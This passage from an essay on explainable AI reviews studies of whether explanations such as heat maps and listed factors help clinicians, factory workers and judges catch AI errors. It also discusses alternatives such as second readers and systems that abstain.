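All four grandmasters improved, one of them by only a single puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. No group of grandmasters took the second set of puzzles without the lesson, so some of the gain may be due to easier puzzles or to practice. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who had learned to predict the program would have scored well even without understanding the idea. The players' comments suggest that they understood at least some of it. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move and planned to retreat the bishop afterward. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square but, after seeing the program's line, explained why the provoked pawn move would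 weaken the opponent later.

The grandmasters learned from examples, as the nurses had, without being given a definition of any concept. They too might have found it hard to say exactly what they had learned. So this experiment passed an intuition from a machine to a person without turning it into steps. That would be valuable in a hospital, because a doctor who had learned to recognize what a network detects could apply it to patients unlike those in the network's training data, though she still would not have a reason to give her patient.

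### What a model uses in general and why it gave one answer

Even a well-tested cue may explain very little about one patient. In the 400 photographs, the total length of men's retinal vessels was about 2% greater than women's, but the variation within each sex was several times larger than that difference. If the lengths follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man has longer vessels than a randomly chosen woman only about 56% of the time. A doctor told that the network had classified a patient as male, and that men tend to have longer vessels, would not know whether vessel length affected the classification. The patient might have unusually short vessels, and the network might have relied on something else.

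The reverse mistake is to treat the trace of one answer as a description of the model. The graph for the woman with high blood pressure shows that preeclampsia was part of the model's computation in her case, but not that it would be for a patient who described the same symptoms in different words. Lindsey and colleagues found parts of the addition calculation active in quite different texts, such as lists of academic references, but only by examining those texts.

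Someone planning ahead mostly needs to know what a system responds to in general, but a patient who asks why her film scored 0.93 needs to know what happened in her case.

General research can still help with the individual case by showing what to test. For example, if engineers have learned that an X-ray network responds to haze, fluid around the lungs and the hospital's mark, they can cover the mark on one film and run the network again. Without the research, they might never have thought to test the mark.

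A hospital could also put the known cues into a simple formula and compare its result with the network's. If the formula gives a patient 0.35 and the network gives her 0.93, most of the network's score must come from something the researchers have not identified, or from a way of combining the cues that the formula lacks. The unidentified factor could be a sign of disease that no doctor knows about or a fault in the scanner, but the radiologist would at least know that the known cues do not account for the score.

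## Do explanations help people catch the machine's mistakes?

Suppose the radiologist sees nothing wrong on the film that scored 0.93. An explanation is supposed to help her decide whether to follow the network or overrule it. Many arguments for explainable AI assume that people who can see why a system gave an answer will notice when the answer is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption on doctors, factory workers and paid volunteers, and the results have mostly been disappointing.

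People over-rely on a system when they follow its output even though it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject output that is right. Efforts to reduce one error often increase the other.

### How selective a reviewer has to be

Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. A reviewer who overrides 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones corrects 30 mistakes but introduces 45, leaving 885 correct answers, fewer than the system's 900. A reviewer who overrides 50% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 36, leaving 914 correct.

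Let a be the share of cases the system gets right, w the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and r the share of its right outputs that she overrides. The share of correct final decisions is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

which is greater than a only if

w / r > a / (1 − a)

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If the system is right 90% of the time, the reviewer improves accuracy only by overriding wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate of right ones. That ratio must exceed 4 for a system that is right 80% of the time, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%.

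The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A radiologist may reasonably accept several extra false alarms to find one more case of pneumonia, and her total number of mistakes would then be a poor measure of her work.

It also shows why overall accuracy can mislead. A reviewer who never overrides the machine gets 900 cases right, more than the first reviewer, but she catches no mistakes. An explanation that only made people more trusting would raise accuracy in the same way. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them follow it more often would have looked like an improvement.

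### Clinicians shown a biased model

For the most direct medical test, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

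The clinicians did two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which gave clinicians a clue that the model was using a shortcut.

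| What clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

A clinician who noticed the highlighted bones and ignored the model would have been about as accurate as without it, so most clinicians evidently did not do this. The heat maps recovered only about 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done nothing or recovered more than half of it. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand what such a map means. These clinicians saw only a few cases from each model, so they had little chance to learn this.

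Explanations also made little difference to how much an AI's advice changed the doses doctors chose in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had given, an AI system's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestions with a list of the facts that had influenced it most. The AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour without the list and 85 ml with it.

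Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment measured influence on doctors' decisions rather than the accuracy of those decisions. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no connection with how closely they followed the explained advice. Clinicians who say they like a coloured trace or a heat map may therefore not be using it to make better decisions.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that doctors treating simulated patients changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing an AI system's suggestion. Many of those changes may have been sensible, since only some of the suggestions were unsafe. But Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly rejected wrong advice about a skin problem.

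### Heat maps in a hospital task and a factory

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. In one experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. In the other, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland looked for defects in pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Everyone saw an AI system's score for each picture, and a random half also saw a heat map.

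From the accuracy figures in the paper, one can work out that the AI was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays and 195 of the 200 boards. The override test then applies directly:

| | Wrong outputs overruled | Right outputs overruled | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 2.1 | 9 |
| Radiologists, heat map | 50.8% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 9 |
| Workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 13 | 39 |
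| Workers, heat map | 96.9% | 1.4% | 69 | 39 |

The factory workers passed the test only when they had heat maps. With the maps, they caught more of the AI's mistakes and rejected fewer of its correct answers than without them, and they did better than the AI alone.

The radiologists also did better with heat maps, but their improvement came from rejecting fewer correct outputs. On average, they judged about 39 or 40 films correctly with the maps and 35 or 36 without them. They also overruled slightly fewer wrong outputs, but the AI made only five mistakes on these films, so that drop could easily be chance. Only the factory workers became more likely to overrule wrong outputs with heat maps, although Hatherley and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the maps have that effect on clinicians.

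Even with heat maps, the radiologists made more mistakes in total than the AI, which judged 45 films correctly. They missed fewer than one of the seven films with lesions on average, compared with the AI's two, but raised about ten false alarms to the AI's three. They therefore raised roughly five extra false alarms for each extra film with a lesion that they found. Many hospitals would accept that if a false alarm usually led to a scan and a missed lesion could be cancer.

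### More than a hundred experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences using Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Neither adding an explanation nor showing how confident the system was made a significant difference.

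People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. With pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

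If so, explanations will be least effective where hospitals most want to use AI, on tasks it does better than their staff. However, the average covers many kinds of explanation and participants, including students and online workers. The factory experiment appeared too late to be included in the analysis, and one good method could easily go unnoticed in an average of many poor ones.

### Doctors who consult language models

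A language model usually gives reasons with its answer, so a doctor who asks it for a diagnosis usually gets an explanation too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* describes a randomised trial from late 2023 in which doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. Some could use GPT-4 along with their usual sources, while the others had only the usual sources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Access to GPT-4 and its explanations hardly helped the doctors, even though GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it.

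Doctors benefited more when they saw the advice after giving their own answers. In Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about what to do, and then saw GPT-4's recommendations. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when the patient was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the patient was a black woman.

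Neither trial was designed to test whether doctors notice when the model is wrong. Ihsan Qazi and others tested this in a 2025 preprint with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. One group saw language model advice without planted errors and scored about 85%. The other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases and scored about 73%. Evidently, neither the fluent reasons given for wrong diagnoses nor their training made the doctors cautious enough. But no group saw the same advice without reasons, so the trial cannot show whether the reasons helped or hurt.

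These trials used models that are now old. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors would have to be more selective in overruling it.

### Judges who override risk scores

In 2023, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported on real cases in which bail judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When judges did so, 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. They seemed more likely to use relevant facts that the algorithm did not have, and less likely to overreact to something striking in the file.

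Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score when deciding bail. Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly at first, and that judges then gradually returned to their old habits.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that risk scores affected the length of sentences but did not clearly reduce reoffending. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young offenders, whom the score rated as high risk. A judge may understand the score and still think a young person deserves less punishment. Overriding the score for that reason is a mistake only if the sole aim of sentencing is to prevent crime.

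None of these studies compared explained scores with unexplained ones. But Kentucky and Virginia used point-based scores that judges could add up themselves, and the scores still did not reduce crime, nor did judges keep using them.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think the results vary because people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. As a rough rule, checking is worthwhile if

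q × L > c

where q is the chance that the system is wrong, L is the cost of an uncaught mistake, and c is the cost of checking. If the system is wrong one time in ten and a mistake takes an hour to put right, a check is worth up to six minutes. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, a check is worth only 36 seconds. (This assumes that checking always finds the mistake.) An explanation that takes as long to check as doing the task alone does not lower c, so people will often ignore it.

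The researchers tested the idea on 731 online volunteers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. For some volunteers it also highlighted a path to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. On the largest mazes, volunteers who saw the path accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, because checking a highlighted path is much quicker than solving the maze. The path made no difference on small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, or on medium ones, where the researchers had expected it to help.

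In further experiments, explanations that were easier to read reduced over-reliance more, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. Doctors treating patients have more at stake than volunteers who earn four dollars, so they may check suggestions more often than the volunteers did, but they also have less time.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to the solution of a hard puzzle, which is slow to find but quick to check. They list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, people and AI together did not do better, and in the remaining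 three they did equally well without the explanation. The failures include several experiments on pretrial detention and reoffending in which people saw which facts had influenced the prediction.

This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, already knowing the experiments' results. A fairer test is to apply their idea to experiments not on their list.

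This idea explains the factory results well. A heat map directed the worker to one part of the board, where a missing component was easy to see. Online volunteers with no factory experience gained nearly as much from the maps. The idea also fits the results for the intensive care doctors, since a list of influential facts cannot show that a dose is right. It fits *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* too, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with heat maps as well. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

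The clinicians with the biased model are a harder case. They could learn something important about the model from a map that highlighted the bones, but not whether the patient had pneumonia. They would have had to work out that the model was using age and then make the diagnosis without the model's help. This supports Fok and Weld's view that a faithful explanation of a model's reasoning may help people repair the model but not judge a single case. It is also a problem for people who want interpretable models mainly so that users can catch mistakes. Fok and Weld report that these models have not led to significantly better decisions than post-hoc explanations.

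The radiologists' results fit only partly. A heat map can direct a radiologist to a suspected lesion, and she can then decide whether it is real. But the map cannot confirm that a film has no lesions, so a radiologist worried about what the network missed still has to search the whole film. The mazes have the same limitation, because a valid path proves that an exit works, but an invalid path does not prove that no valid one exists.

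A bail judge can check even less, because no fact available at the hearing can verify a prediction about the next six months. She can verify the program's inputs, such as whether the defendant really missed two hearings, and an explanation that lists the inputs makes this quicker. Beyond that, she can only consider whether she knows something relevant that isn't among them.

### Why an accurate system may not produce good decisions

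Buijsman uses evidence of this kind against the view that accuracy is enough. Defenders of that view want the best outcomes, but in medicine and law a person usually decides what to do with the system's output. Improving the system may therefore do little to improve the final decisions, and can even make them worse.

In one experiment he cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applicants with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time. They spent less time on the task and clicked less, as the rule about the effort of checking would predict. People can also rely on AI too little. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people kept their own first answer in 72% of disagreements with a system that was right 86% of the time.

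Telling people how accurate a system is has surprisingly little effect on how often they agree with it. In one experiment, people who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who were told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. A hospital that relies on validation has to communicate the results to its doctors, and this finding suggests that putting an accuracy figure on a label will not be enough.

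Buijsman also points out that a decision-making system needs ways to correct itself. When a Tesla mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down, a driver could guess why, but many mistakes are less obvious. If nobody knows why a system went wrong, it is harder for the person affected to object to its reasoning and for engineers to prevent the same mistake.

This is a good argument against judging a system by its accuracy alone, but it does not yet favour explanations, since most experiments found that they barely help. Buijsman replies that people who saw the explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do. He concludes that the explanations did not produce understanding, so we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would do. He may be right, but there will be no evidence for this until someone tests an explanation that does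 produce understanding.

An experiment with reasoning puzzles gives him some support. People who received only a chatbot's answers relied on it more than people who also received explanations, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. But Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which forcing people to think about an AI's advice, for instance by making them wait for it, led them to follow fewer correct recommendations as well as fewer wrong ones. The participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

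Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite all this, its outcomes give no reason to object to it. He therefore disagrees with London less than it seems, because the patient trials London wants would count the doctors' mistakes as well as the system's.

### Giving the system a different job

Buijsman mainly proposes giving AI roles in which someone can explain the final decision without referring to the AI, so that no one has to check its answer. Examples are the insurer's program that only approves claims and the sepsis system that suggests tests.

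A bail program could work like the sepsis system. It would give the judge a list of questions to look into instead of a score, such as whether the defendant was in hospital on the day he missed a hearing, or whether someone can bring him to court. The judge would base her decision on the answers and could state them as her reasons. The program might still influence her through its choice of questions. If its lists repeatedly included questions about missed hearings but never about family support, the defence lawyer would have to raise family support herself.

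#### Second readers

A hospital could also have the network and the radiologist read each film independently. Buijsman cites a Swedish breast screening study in which one radiologist and an AI system replaced the usual two radiologists. Any mammogram that either flagged went on to further assessment. This saved work and improved cancer detection. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also reports that AI for detecting bleeding in the brain performed best as a second reader.

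Suppose 100 of 1,000 films show pneumonia. The radiologist and the network each find 85 of these, and each raises 90 false alarms on the other 900. If their mistakes are unrelated and the hospital follows up every film that either one flags, it will find about 98 cases and have 171 false alarms. That is 13 fewer missed patients than with the radiologist alone, but 81 more false alarms. In practice the gain will be smaller, because very faint patches are hard for both to detect.

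The radiologist should record her reading before she sees the network's. Otherwise she may adopt its answer, and the two readings will not be independent. When they disagree, someone still has to decide which to rely on. Another test is the best solution if it is cheap. A second radiologist could also read the film without knowing whether the first radiologist or the network flagged it.

In court, a second reader could protect defendants from harsh judges. The judge would decide without seeing the score. If she ordered detention but the program rated the defendant as low risk, a second judge would hear the case afresh. Everyone detained would have reasons from at least one judge who had not relied on the program. If the first judge detained 300 people and the program rated 60 of them as low risk, the court would need 60 extra hearings. The second judge might guess why a case had come to her,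 unless the court also sent her some detention cases at random. If the score was based on arrests, people from heavily policed neighbourhoods would get a second hearing less often.

#### Systems that abstain

Some systems give no answer when they are unsure. Suppose the X-ray network makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 films, 60 of them on the 200 films where it is least confident. If it passes those 200 to a radiologist without giving a score, it makes 40 mistakes on the other 800. A radiologist who reads 85% of the difficult films correctly makes 30. The total falls from 100 mistakes to 70, and nobody has to decide whether to trust the network on a particular film.

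In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and others at Google tested a more sophisticated version on past British mammograms. A second program learned when to use the AI's reading and when to defer to radiologists. Compared with the usual readings, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. Because this result was calculated from old records, it does not show how radiologists would behave if they received only the difficult films.

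Abstaining works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. In the tests by Chapagai and colleagues, the network's confidence separated correct flags from false alarms only moderately well. A network that relies on the hospital's mark may be very confident about every marked film, and would then pass none of them to the radiologist. Patients whose films the network read would also get no human reason for the result. A hospital might accept this for a clear film, as the insurer does for an approved claim, but a missed case of pneumonia harms the patient, whereas a wrongly paid claim does not harm the customer.

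#### The price in accuracy

Hiding the system's answer from the person who decides can also reduce accuracy. In the earlier example, the system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. Suppose a doctor gets 850 right alone and 885 right when she sees its output. If the hospital hides the output so that she can explain every decision herself, she gets 35 fewer cases right than if she saw it, and 50 fewer than the system would get by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually do better with AI advice than without it, which suggests that this loss often occurs.

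The loss may be worth accepting in bail decisions, where the system's accuracy is in doubt and the defendant has a strong claim to reasons. It is harder to defend for pneumonia, since most patients would presumably prefer the treatment they need to a diagnosis their doctor can fully explain. A second reader or a system that suggests tests might avoid the loss altogether, but there is little evidence about how well such arrangements work in general. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. On average, these combinations slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone (g = 0.22), but with so few results, the difference could easily be due to chance.
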